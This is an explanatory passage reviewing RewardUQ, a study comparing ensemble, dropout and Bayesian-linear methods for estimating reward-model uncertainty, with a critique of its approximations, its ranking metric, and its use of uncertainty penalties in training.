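*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. Two train several versions of part of the model and measure how much their scores differ. The third switches off random parts of a single model and measures how much the scores change. The fourth, which is explicitly Bayesian, represents each prompt-response pair by a vector $z$ from a language model, scores it as $\theta \cdot z$, and puts a Gaussian prior on the weights $\theta$.

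To approximate the posterior, the Bayesian method finds the MAP estimate and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature at the peak. The inverse of its covariance matrix is

$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I$$

where $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ represent the preferred and the rejected response in comparison $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of that preference and $\lambda$ is the strength of the prior. The agent at the fork, who chose left four times and right once, can serve as a check. The formula gives the difference between the two rewards a standard deviation of 0.81, close to the exact 0.85.

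However, the experiments leave out the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$ so that updates take less computation. These factors are never above 1/4, so without them every comparison counts at least four times as much as it should. At the fork, the standard deviation would fall to 0.43. The formula for the MAP estimate also averages over the comparisons while $H$ sums over them, so the same $\lambda$ implies a much stronger prior for the estimate than for its uncertainty. The Bayesian intervals therefore don't come from an exact posterior, although they may still be useful for ranking responses by uncertainty.

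*RewardUQ* trains these methods on three sets of preferences, with base models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and evaluates them on a standard benchmark. Its ranking score rises when a method is confident in correct predictions and falls when it is confident in wrong ones. The Bayesian method had the best score in most settings, but an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of the three training sets. The base model's size and earlier training mattered most. The Bayesian method and the small networks did much better when the base model had already been trained as a reward model.

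The ranking score counts a method as confident in a preference only if the separate intervals for the two responses don't overlap, which ignores the correlation between their scores. At the fork, each reward had a standard deviation of about 0.82, so intervals of one standard deviation avoid overlapping only if the estimates differ by more than about 1.64. But the standard deviation of the difference was 0.85. A method can therefore assign a fairly high probability to one response being better and still count as unconfident.

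Several researchers use such uncertainty to subtract a penalty from uncertain scores during training. If the posterior is right and the goal is the highest expected reward, this penalty isn't needed, because the posterior mean already discounts weak evidence. Suppose the prior for each response's reward is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The data give an estimate of 2 for response A, with a noise variance of 3, and an estimate of 1 for response B, with a noise variance of 0.25. The posterior means are 0.5 and 0.8, so the learner prefers B without any penalty. An extra penalty makes sense for a developer who is averse to risk or doubts the posterior. Doubt about the posterior seems the more important reason for language models, because training searches for responses with high scores and may find those where the posterior is most mistaken. *RewardUQ* doesn't train any language model on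 its scores, so it doesn't show how well the four methods would work in such training.
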